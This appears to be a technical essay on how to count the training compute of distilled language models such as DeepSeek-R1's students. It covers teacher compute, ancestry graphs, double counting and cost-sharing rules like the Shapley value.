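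The ratio varies widely across other teacher-student pairs. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, took about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, according to the joint essay by Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives. Shirgaonkar and colleagues taught the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 with the 405B version, whose training compute Epoch AI puts at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia developed Llama-Nemotron Ultra from that same 405B model and trained it partly on text from R1, so the student's own training took more than ten times as much compute as that of its teacher, R1.

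| Student | Teacher | Cumulative ÷ student-only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | 57 |
| DistilBERT | BERT | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 7.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra 253B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 |

The same base model can fall at either end of the range, depending on its teacher. Counting the teacher's compute raises an 8B Llama model's total about sixfold with R1 as the teacher and 57-fold with Llama 3.1 405B. Yet R1 is the stronger reasoner, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much a student learned.

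The 70B student shows the same problem in a different way. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 but does significantly worse on benchmarks, which Epoch AI attributes to better algorithms at DeepSeek. A student of R1 can therefore benefit from efficiency gains that aren't included in any FLOP count. Adding the teacher's compute counts only the FLOP that DeepSeek spent, so a more efficient teacher adds less to its students' totals.

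### Reading the totals

A student's cumulative compute is by definition greater than its teacher's training compute, even when the student is much weaker. The 1.5B student's cumulative compute is larger than the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 and slightly larger than the student-only compute of the 32B model. Ranking models by cumulative compute would put the 1.5B student above a 32B model trained without a teacher.

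Including the shared T also obscures real differences between students. From the smallest student to the largest, student-only compute rises by a factor of 39, but cumulative compute rises by a factor of only 2.7. The 32B student scores 17 points higher than the 7B student on the 2024 AIME, with 4.6 times the student-only compute but only 1.6 times the cumulative compute. An analyst who used cumulative compute to predict scores would find six students of very different ability with similar compute totals.

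Student-only compute has the opposite fault, since it would be the same if the teacher had been useless. Together, though, the two totals bound counterfactual compute. Cumulative compute is the upper bound, and student-only compute is the lower bound as long as the teacher helped, because a student without a teacher would still need its base model or a better one. For the 70B student, the bounds are 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which differ by less than the threefold error that Epoch AI allows in its most confident estimates. For the 1.5B student, the upper bound is more than 20 times the lower one, so the choice of count matters far more than any error in the inputs.

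Cumulative totals also cannot be added together. The six in the table sum to about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that counts R1's training six times; counting it once gives 1.6 × 10²⁵. An estimate of the compute behind a family of models or a country's models would need to count each teacher once or divide its compute among its students.

### The cost of making a student now

Marginal compute is between 0.1% and 1.2% of student-only compute, an amount a university group could afford. Denain and Wu assume that fine-tuning runs at 15 to 35% of peak. At 25%, training the 7B student would take about 500 H800 hours, or $1,000 at the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek uses in its accounts. The 70B student would cost about $10,000. Generating the samples cost another $10,000. By the same accounting, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million.

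For small students, most of the marginal compute is generation. G is 18 times F for the 1.5B student, and F exceeds G only for students above about 27 billion parameters. Whether to include G depends on who is making the student. DeepSeek had already generated the 800,000 samples to fine-tune V3's base model while developing R1, so its extra compute for each student was F alone. A developer who had R1's weights but not the samples would also need to generate them, which for the 1.5B student would bring the marginal compute to about 19 times F.

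The same overlap can cause double counting. The 5,000 hours that DeepSeek spent on fine-tuning data are part of R1's published total of 147,000, so an estimator who takes T from that total and then adds G counts those hours twice. The error is negligible in the cumulative totals, where G is less than 0.1%, but it would matter for a model whose teacher wrote much of its pretraining data.

### When generation is a large item

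Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, was pretrained partly on a large amount of text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their joint essay, Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives estimate that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model. They call phi-4 a relatively extreme case because it is known for its unusually high share of synthetic data.

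The contrast with R1's students follows from the formulas for generation and training, which give

G ÷ student-only compute = ⅓ × (teacher parameters ÷ student parameters) × (tokens generated ÷ tokens trained on)

R1's students read trillions of tokens in pretraining and only a few billion from R1, so the last factor is tiny. phi-4's pretraining data, however, included text from its teacher, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's size is not public, but suppose it has 200 billion active parameters, about 14 times as many as phi-4. G would then reach 25% if GPT-4o wrote only one token for every 19 that phi-4 trained on. A developer can also train on the same synthetic text several times, which raises F without raising G.

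Phi-4 started from random weights and trained on GPT-4o's text during pretraining, so its B is zero and its pretraining counts as F. On the essay's figure, its marginal compute is about 1.25 times its student-only compute, whereas for R1's students marginal compute is the smaller of the two. Phi-4's marginal total includes a full pretraining run, rather than just a small addition to someone else's base model.

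Even here, leaving out G changes the total by only a quarter, which is well within the error of most compute estimates and much less than the effect of leaving out T for any of R1's students. Including GPT-4o's training compute would change phi-4's cumulative total more, but OpenAI has not published it.

### Experiments and failed runs

None of the three sums includes the experiments that come before a final training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and trial runs from its GPU hours. Before scaling up R1's training, DeepSeek tested its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, and R1's total leaves out those hours too. Cumulative compute therefore covers only what is needed to repeat the successful runs, which is less than DeepSeek used in total.

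The missing part may be larger than everything in the table. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies, using stock-market filings for two of them. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek resembles these companies, its total R&D compute spending was 4 to 10 times the cost of its final runs. The multiple would be lower in FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

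If every developer's experiments used the same multiple of its final run's compute, leaving them out would not affect a comparison between models. But a company behind the frontier can learn from published work or from the outputs of stronger models, so it may need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. If the idea is right, comparing final runs understates how much more compute the leading developers used to develop their models.

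## Where to stop counting a model's ancestry

The cumulative totals for DeepSeek-R1's students stop at the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 and of the students' base models. But earlier models generated some of the training data for those models, and these earlier models had predecessors too. Moving the stopping point back one step can multiply a small model's total by five, so anyone estimating these totals needs a good reason for where they stop.

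Researchers describe a model's ancestry as a directed graph in which each model or dataset is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if A directly influenced the making of B. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) introduced such a graph for the whole industry, covering datasets, models and applications. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the ancestry of one model family at a time. It covers 15 families, traced by hand, and records 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets and other artifacts, some of which are nine steps away from the finished model. The map for OLMo 3, an unusually well-documented open model family, has 681 nodes and 1,357 arrows.

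Hong and colleagues think a map of a model's dependencies can leave some out, but whoever makes it should define where the tracing stops. They stop at a website, an AI service or another foundation model. They also sort dependencies into 13 types. A compute count should include those in which one model's weights or outputs were used to train another, but it can ignore some others, such as testing a model on a benchmark, which doesn't change its weights.

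### Counting each run once

An estimator assigns each node in such a graph only the FLOP spent at that step, which is the training compute for a model and the generation compute for a synthetic dataset. A model's cumulative compute is the sum of the FLOP for the model and all its ancestors, with each node counted once.

Adding up the teachers' totals can count the same compute twice. Suppose that model A takes 100 units of compute to train, B learns from A's text, and C learns from text by both. The sum for C then includes A's 100 units once in A's total and again in B's.

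| Model | Learns from | Own compute | Own compute + teachers' totals | Each run counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | A | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| C | A and B | 10 | 230 | 130 |

The figure of 230 for C includes A twice, once directly and once inside B's total. The error grows with the number of routes back to a shared ancestor. If every model in a series takes one unit of compute to train and learns from all the earlier ones, adding its teachers' totals to its own unit gives the nth model 2ⁿ⁻¹ units, while the true figure is n. The fifth model gets 16 units instead of 5. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, that mistake would make its measured lag almost nine months too short.

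R1's students have two teachers, R1 and V3, and DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, V3-Base. About 600,000 of the students' training samples came from an R1 checkpoint. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and DeepSeek took many of them from V3's fine-tuning data or had V3 write out the reasoning. Adding the two teachers' compute totals would count V3-Base twice, which would raise the 7B student's cumulative compute from 4.2 × 10²⁴ to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and shorten its lag by more than four months.

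### The apparent circle between V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear to be each other's teachers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that V3 learned to reason partly from an R1 model, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that R1 started from V3-Base and also learned from V3's outputs. If this dependence were truly circular, adding each teacher's total to its student's would never end, and counting each training run once would give both models the same total.

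*Metadata and provenance management* (2010), a work on recording how scientific data came about, explains that nothing can be among its own causes, so a model's ancestry can't contain a circle. An apparent circle means that one name covers several checkpoints. Here "V3" can mean the pretrained model or the finished chat model, and "R1" can mean the released model or an earlier internal one.

| Checkpoint | Starting weights | What other models contributed |
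|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Random | Nothing deliberate |
| Internal R1 model | Not named | Not described |
| V3 | V3-Base | Reasoning data derived from the internal R1 model; other answers from DeepSeek-V2.5 |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | No model-written answers |
| R1 | V3-Base | Reasoning samples from R1-Zero; rewriting, judging and fine-tuning data from V3 |

The internal R1 model gave accurate answers, but they were long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore used them to train expert models for areas such as maths and code, and had the experts write V3's reasoning data. Later, V3 rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable form and judged answers that simple rules could not check. Each model drew only on earlier ones. V3 drew on V3-Base and the internal R1 model, and the released R1 drew on V3.

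DeepSeek describes V3's fine-tuning without saying which base model it used for the internal R1 model, so it is unclear how much compute that model adds to the count. It adds only some reinforcement learning if DeepSeek built it on V3-Base, but another pretraining run if DeepSeek used an older model.

DeepSeek-V2.5 is an ancestor either way, since it wrote some of V3's training answers for tasks such as role-play and simple questions. It has 21 billion active parameters. If it trained on as many tokens as V3, its pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting that compute would shorten the 7B student's lag by nearly three months. That is a large correction for a model that contributed some everyday answers, which human annotators then checked. The ancestry graph records the link between the two models but doesn't measure how much V3 gained from it.

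### What the $6 million figure leaves out

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use V3 to show how narrow accounting can mislead. They point out that DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling R1, yet V3's widely quoted $6 million budget excludes R1's training. They conclude that the project looked far cheaper than it was.

V3's exact figure is $5.576 million, for 2.788 million GPU hours at $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million, training on longer texts for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. The breakdown has no entry for the internal R1 model, so Casper and colleagues appear to be right about the omission, but the missing amount is probably small. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data at $294,000. If the internal model cost the same, including it would raise V3's figure by about 5%. The omission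 would be large only if the internal model had needed its own pretraining run.

Leaving R1 out of V3's ancestry would barely change the compute count, but it would hide a source of V3's ability. When DeepSeek tested the R1-derived reasoning data on V2.5, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 31.1% to 37.4%.

DeepSeek's research is probably a much bigger omission than R1. If the final training run took the same share of R&D compute spending as Denain and Wu found at three other companies, a $5.576 million run would correspond to a total of $25 million to $58 million. The $6 million figure may well leave out most of what DeepSeek spent, but R1 accounts for very little of the missing amount.

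### Synthetic data in the base model

Four of R1's six students started from Qwen2.5 models, which had teachers too. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes an expansion of the pretraining data from 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct wrote part of the new data, especially text on mathematics, code and factual knowledge. Other Qwen2 models scored and filtered the data.

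By the usual formula, pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens takes 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen2.5-7B's own pretraining took 7.6 × 10²³. If Qwen2-72B counts as a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B's total rises fivefold and its lag shrinks by a full year, although most people would call it an ordinary pretrained model. The 7B student of R1 inherits the same ancestor. Adding it raises the student's cumulative compute from 4.2 × 10²⁴ to 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes another four months off its lag. (This assumes that Qwen2-Math-72B started from Qwen2-72B, as its name suggests, so that the pretraining counts once.)

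The ancestry of the Qwen models also appears circular. Qwen2.5 trained on data from Qwen2.5-Coder, and the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists text from Qwen2.5's corpus in the coding model's training data. The two projects exchanged datasets, so giving each dataset its own node removes the circle. It also adds a possible ancestor, CodeQwen1.5, an older model that the Qwen team used to write synthetic data for Qwen2.5-Coder.

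Synthetic pretraining data has since become much more common. The data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). If the generator had 8 billion active parameters, generating them took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 70 times as much as generating the samples for R1's students.

About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rephrased web text, though. A model adds less of its own knowledge when it rephrases a page than when it solves a problem, so counting the generator's whole training run seems harder to justify here than for R1's worked solutions. Counting the compute used to generate the text is reasonable in both cases.

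### Chatbot answers on the web

DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of the AI detectors they used. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. These rates imply a share of about 9% in July 2024, the cutoff date for V3-Base's data.

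These shares count pages rather than tokens, and they include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot edited. Developers also filter what they collect. The share was 27.5% on the least-connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a training set that favours well-known sites would contain less text written or edited by chatbots.

Counting the chatbots behind this text would make cumulative totals almost useless. Nobody knows which model wrote which page, and nearly every recent model's total would include compute from the same few teachers. If an estimator added 10²⁵ FLOP to each of R1's students to cover these chatbots, the ratio of the largest student's total to the smallest's would fall from 2.7 to 1.5.

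Stopping at the web is therefore sensible, but it biases lag estimates. These compare a recent model with an older frontier model, which trained on a web with less AI-written text. The recent model gets slightly more uncounted help from such text, so the effect doesn't cancel out in the comparison.

### Samples that the developer threw away

DeepSeek discarded R1's answers if they were wrong, mixed languages, or were hard to read. No student trained on the rejected answers, but they belong in generation compute because DeepSeek had to generate them to find the good ones. Anyone repeating the procedure would have to do the same.

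If a developer keeps a fraction a of the tokens it generates, then

generation compute = 2 × teacher parameters × tokens kept ÷ a

Even if only 1 in 100 of R1's samples were kept, generating the data for its students would take only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, after doubling the estimate to account for R1's demanding attention mechanism. That would add 1% to 2% to the 7B student's cumulative compute. But it would multiply the student's marginal compute by about 30, so undercounting rejected samples can badly understate the compute needed to copy a model's abilities.

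Checking the samples takes compute too. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a paper on a European multilingual model, describes using Qwen2.5-Math-7B to answer rewritten maths questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then graded the answers, and the developers kept only those that scored at least 9 out of 10. The grading probably took more compute than the writing, because the larger model uses over four times as much compute to read a token as the smaller one uses to write it.

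### Failed runs and exploratory research

Failed runs differ from rejected samples because a developer who already knows what works can skip them. Some failed runs are easy to assign to a particular model. *Olmo 3* (2025) criticizes single dollar figures such as V3's, because the OLMo 3 developers ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings. For supervised fine-tuning they tried four learning rates, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours on each. If they kept one run, the other three took about 27,600 GPU hours, or 2% of the total implied by their $2.75 million cost estimate at $2 an hour. An estimator could include such runs without changing the total much.

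General research is much larger and harder to assign. In March 2026, Denain and Wu published final-run shares through Epoch AI of 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, but these shares come from budgets of very different sizes. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million over slightly later 12-month periods.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final runs. The 90% confidence interval for that model's cost is $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

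These shares affect lags only when they differ between companies. If FLOP were proportional to spending, counting research would multiply OpenAI's compute by about 10, Z.ai's by 8 and MiniMax's by 4. Z.ai's lag behind OpenAI would then grow by about two months, and MiniMax's by about six. The actual FLOP multiples are probably lower for all three companies.

Research still fits poorly into the ancestry graph. One experiment can inform many later models, including other companies' models if the developer publishes the result, so its compute can't be assigned to a single model. R&D spending also includes synthetic data generation, so adding it to an estimate that already includes generation compute would count that compute twice. Comparing research spending between companies makes more sense than dividing it among models.

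### Wide and narrow boundaries

People who favour including distant ancestors argue that the count is more complete. R1's students would not exist without V3-Base, so a count that omits it understates the compute needed to make them. But completeness gives no natural place to stop, because a complete count would eventually include the chatbots that wrote text found on ordinary web pages. It would also include all of V2.5's pretraining, even though V2.5 contributed little.

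The number of generations counted matters less when each ancestor used much less compute than its descendant. Suppose that each year's frontier model learned from the previous year's and used five times as much compute. Counting every ancestor would add 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on, or 25% of the newest model's own compute, and the most recent ancestor would account for 20 of those 25 percentage points. But small students often have teachers larger than themselves, so a single extra ancestor can make up most of the total.

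Casper and colleagues argue for a wide boundary because it is harder to game. Under a narrow one, a developer can put most of its compute into a teacher, distill a small student and report only the student's compute. This argument is strong when the count is used for regulation, since developers have complete records and a motive to report low numbers. It is weaker for estimates by outsiders, who can only count the ancestors they know about. A wide boundary would then give a higher total to a developer that documents its teachers than to one that does not.

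The main argument for a narrow boundary is that it is easier to measure. Calculating student-only compute requires just one model's parameter count and number of training tokens. Even for openly available models and datasets, records are often inconsistent, which is one reason Casper and colleagues would exempt them. But leaving out a teacher treats its compute as zero, which can be a worse error than a rough guess. Even if R1's training compute were a third of the current estimate, the 1.5B student's cumulative compute would still be eight times its student-only compute.

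A narrow boundary gives Qwen2.5-7B the same compute as a model of equal size trained on 18 trillion tokens of human writing, so comparisons can be unfair even though the boundary treats every model in the same way. A wide boundary avoids this, but only if the estimator also applies it to the frontier model. Counting teachers for the open model alone would make its lag look shorter than it is.

The best compromise for estimating a lag is to include models whose outputs the developer deliberately used for training, count each run once, and leave out web text and general research. Whoever makes the estimate should also name the next known ancestor left out and say how much including it would change the result. For R1's 7B student, that ancestor is Qwen2-72B, and including it would shorten the lag by four months.

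## Dividing a teacher's compute among its students

An estimator who counts R1's compute toward its 7B student must also decide how much of it to count. DeepSeek trained R1 once, then used it to make six students and to answer questions from the public. R1's training compute (T, about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP including the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3) is what accountants call a joint cost, because it supports everything R1 does and no single use caused it.

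An attribution rule sets the share of T that each student bears. The main options are these five.

| Rule | Teacher compute that one student bears |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Everything | T |
| Equal split | T ÷ n, where n is the number of students |
| Share by use | T × tokens written for the student ÷ all tokens the teacher writes |
| Shapley value | The student's average addition to the cost, over every order in which the students could join |

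The 7B student's total is 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP if none of R1's training compute is counted and 4.2 × 10²⁴ if all of it is. Splitting R1's training compute equally among the six students adds 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to each, bringing the 7B student's total to 1.3 × 10²⁴. Treating R1 as a seventh product would lower each share to 5.0 × 10²³, but the total would still round to 1.3 × 10²⁴. The students also share the compute used to generate the training samples, but it is too small to matter here.

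Share by use gives a far lower figure. The six students trained on the same 4.3 billion tokens, so each is assigned about 0.7 billion. Nobody knows how much else R1 has generated, because anyone can download it and run a copy. But once R1 had generated 330 billion tokens in total, the 7B student's share of R1's training compute would be less than 1% of the student's own. Busbridge and colleagues cite volumes of up to billions of tokens a day for OpenAI's models in 2021, and at 3 billion a day R1 would pass 330 billion in under four months. For a popular teacher, share by use therefore soon adds almost nothing to a student's compute. If R1 had generated only the students' training samples, share by use would give the same result as the equal split.

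### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns or spends together. *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* (2023) gives the version for costs: each party pays the cost it is expected to add if the parties join in random order. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

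- The shares add up to the total cost.
- Parties that add the same costs pay the same.
- A party that adds no cost pays nothing.
- The shares for two separate costs can be worked out separately and added.

Let c(S) be the teacher compute that a group of students S needs, and let s be the number of students in that group. The share of student i is then

share of i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [c(S with i) − c(S)]

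where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the students in S join before i does. The second is the compute that i adds when it joins them.

Now suppose that any group of students, even a group of one, needs the whole teacher. Then c(S) is T for every group except the empty one, where it is 0. Student i adds T if nobody has joined before it and adds nothing otherwise, so only the empty group contributes to the sum:

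share of i = [0! × (n − 1)! ÷ n!] × T = T ÷ n

If every student needs all of R1, the first student to join is assigned all of the teacher's compute. Each of the n students has a one in n chance of being first, so the Shapley value is the same as an equal split.

Computer scientists have applied the same logic to shared machines. *FaasMeter* (2024) describes a system that measures the energy use of small programs running on one server. The system divides the server's idle power, which the server draws whichever programs are running, evenly among them. Exact Shapley values for the total energy use would require readings for every combination of programs, so FaasMeter approximates them. Six students form 63 possible groups, but anyone dividing a teacher's compute among them would still have to know the least compute an adequate teacher would need for each group.

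### How strong a teacher a student needs

Small students may not need all of R1. The best evidence comes from the experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, who trained their models on anything from a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. From 697 distillation runs they fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%:

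Lₛ = Lₜ + k × (u ÷ N^α + v ÷ D^β)^γ

k = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ ÷ (d × L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c₁ × f)

Here Lₛ is the student's loss, Lₜ is the teacher's, N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it learns from. L₀ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The term added to Lₜ is the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens.

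The teacher's size and training data enter the formula only through the teacher's loss, Lₜ, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students even if one took ten times as much compute to train. T measures the compute used to train a teacher, so it can be a poor guide to how much that teacher helps a student.

The factor k creates what researchers call the capacity gap, in which a better teacher eventually produces a worse student. Take a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. With the fitted constants, ordinary training gives it a loss of 2.37. A teacher with a loss of 2.0 brings that down to 2.28, and a teacher at 1.7 brings it down to 2.25, but a teacher at 1.5 leaves it at 2.29. Busbridge and colleagues saw the gap in their own runs, and they attribute it to the student finding a more capable teacher harder to imitate. (The numbers in this example are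 an extrapolation. By their formula for ordinary training, even their largest model, trained on 512 billion tokens, would have a loss of about 1.9.)

The best teacher for a small student is therefore weaker, and usually takes less compute to train, than the best teacher for a large one. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had already proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues describe that relationship as linear and consider it a special case of their own. They say it holds when developers train the teachers with the best balance of size and data.

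It is uncertain how far this applies to R1's students. Busbridge and colleagues distilled on full output probabilities, and they cite R1's small models as examples of the alternative, training on generated text. They expect their broader findings to carry over but cannot be sure. Most of their models also scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the models' losses are weak evidence about reasoning.

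If small students could have learned from teachers that used less compute, dividing T becomes what economists call an airport problem. Thomson (2024), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, defines this as sharing the cost of a facility that, once built for the user with the greatest need, serves everyone else at no extra cost. The standard example is a runway long enough for the largest aircraft. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that an existing rule for landing charges gives the Shapley value. Under this rule, all aircraft share equally the cost of the length that the smallest one needs. All but the smallest then share equally the cost of the extra length that the next smallest needs, and so on, until the largest aircraft pays alone for the final stretch.

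To apply this to R1, we assume that the compute needed for an adequate teacher is proportional to the student's size, and that only the 70B student needs a teacher with all of R1's compute.

| Student | Teacher needed (% of T) | Share borne (% of T) | Share borne (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 7B | 10.0 | 1.9 | 6.7 × 10²² |
| 8B | 11.4 | 2.3 | 8.0 × 10²² |
| 14B | 20.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
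| 32B | 45.7 | 18.0 | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 70B | 100.0 | 72.3 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The 7B student's share is a sixth of the first 2.1% of T plus a fifth of the next 7.9%, or 1.9% of T in total. This result depends heavily on the assumed needs. If every student up to 14B needed a teacher with half of R1's compute, the 7B student's share would be 8.3% of T, or 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Finding the true needs would take a separate distillation run for each pairing of student and teacher.

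The next table gives the 7B student's total compute under each rule. The last column converts the added compute into months, assuming frontier compute grows fivefold a year.

| Rule | Share of T (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) | Lag shortened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7.6 × 10²³ | – |
| Share by use, if R1 writes 1 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 7.6 × 10²³ | Less than a day |
| Shapley value, needs proportional to size | 6.7 × 10²² | 8.2 × 10²³ | Under 3 weeks |
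| Equal split, or Shapley value if all need R1 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| Everything | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | About 13 months |

### When students have to cover the cost of their teacher

The attribution rule also affects whether distillation saves compute. Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training under four versions of their compute budget, F + a × G + b × T, where a and b are each 0 or 1 and determine whether the budget includes the teacher's two compute terms, G and T.

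| a | b | Situation | Which gives the better student for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Teacher and its stored outputs already exist | Distillation, up to a budget that rises with student size |
| 1 | 0 | Teacher exists but still has to produce outputs | Distillation, up to a budget that rises with student size |
| 0 | 1 | Developer must train the teacher, then reuses its outputs | Ordinary training, until the two converge at very large budgets |
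| 1 | 1 | Developer trains and runs the teacher for one student | Ordinary training, until the two converge at very large budgets |

The answer reverses when b goes from 0 to 1. With b = 0, the student benefits from compute outside its own budget. With b = 1, one budget has to train both models, and the teacher's share never updates the student's weights. Distillation could win only if learning from the teacher were better than learning directly from the data by enough to make up for training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues did not expect it to win, since it would have to beat direct training on the very objective that direct training optimizes. For this case, they recommended ordinary training without qualification in their preprint, but softened that to "generally preferable" in the version published at the 2025 ICML machine learning conference.

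Even when none of the teacher's compute is counted, distillation's advantage over ordinary training eventually disappears. Distillation speeds up learning, but the student's size limits what it can represent, and ordinary training reaches the same limit given enough data. Larger students take longer to approach that limit, so distillation helps them over a wider range of compute budgets.

The choice of a and b also changes which teacher a developer should build. If only the compute used to run the teacher counts, the best teacher is a small one trained on a very large amount of data. If only the compute used to train it counts, the best teacher has the usual compute-optimal balance of size and data. When both count, a student under about 3 billion parameters with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP does best if most of that budget goes to training the teacher. At 10²⁵ FLOP, most of the budget should be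 split equally between training the student and running the teacher.

An equal split sets b to 1/n, which lies between these cases. Training a teacher purely for distillation saves compute once

n > T ÷ compute saved per student

where the saving is measured after paying for G. With six students, each would have to save an average of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to justify R1, which is about three quarters of the compute used to train the 7B student itself. DeepSeek did not need savings on that scale, because it wanted R1 as a product anyway.

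In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (ICML 2026), Lambert and Luccioni measured a similar break-even point in energy. The teacher was an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, and the students were OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion. They fine-tuned each student in three ways on a single Nvidia H100: on a dataset's original answers, on the teacher's stored probabilities, and on answers the teacher wrote. The datasets covered instruction following, mathematics and coding. They stopped training each student when its loss stopped improving.

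| Student | Original answers (kWh) | Teacher's probabilities (kWh) | Teacher's answers (kWh) | Students needed to break even, probabilities | Students needed to break even, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.00 | 16.90 | 16.65 | 10 | 11 |
| 7B | 19.50 | 28.40 | 28.25 | 5–6 | 6 |
| 13B | 34.60 | 42.50 | 40.70 | 4 | 2–3 |

The teacher used 11.0 kWh to produce its probabilities and 10.6 kWh to write answers, whatever the size of the student. Distilled students reached the stopping point sooner, which saved some training energy. The break-even number is the teacher's energy divided by that saving. For a 7B student trained on probabilities, it is 11.0 ÷ (18.45 − 16.35), or about 5.2. Small students save less energy per run, so more of them have to share the teacher's outputs. (The paper prints the last number in the table as 23, but its own measurements give 10.60 ÷ 4.50, or 2.4.)

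These figures cover only energy. The distilled 7B students kept 78% to 79% of the teacher's average benchmark performance, while the students trained on the original answers kept 90%. The gap was wider at 13B, with 82% to 85% for the distilled students and 99% for the others. Sharing the teacher's outputs among more students lowers the energy per student but does not narrow that gap. The comparison students were also partly distilled, because one of their datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions distilled from R1.

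Lambert and Luccioni count the energy used to run the teacher, but not the energy used to train it. If their teacher was trained on 5 trillion tokens, using chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and draw 0.65 kW (the average Lambert and Luccioni assume for an H100), its training would have used about 430,000 kWh. Each distilled 7B student saves 2.1 kWh, so it would take more than 200,000 of them to recover that energy. Dividing the energy used to run the teacher among a handful of students can make distillation worthwhile, but with savings this small, a handful of students would recover almost none of the training energy.

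*Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), a study of machine translation, instead spreads the footprint of distillation over the text that a student later translates. The emissions of its 16-million-parameter English-to-Spanish students fell below the teacher's once they had translated between 37,000 and about 1 million tokens, depending on the method. Small models offset the footprint of distillation quickly because they use less energy to run, but a count of training compute leaves out those savings.

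### Four tests of the rules

A good rule would give shares that add up to T, keep a student's count stable when someone releases another student, be hard to manipulate, and need only public data. None of the five rules meets all four criteria.

| Rule | Shares add up to T | Stable when new students appear | Extra releases leave the count unchanged | Data public for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No (total is 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
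| Everything | No (total is n × T) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal split | Yes | No | No | T is, n is not |
| Share by use | Yes, across all users | No | No | No |
| Shapley value | Yes | No | No | No |

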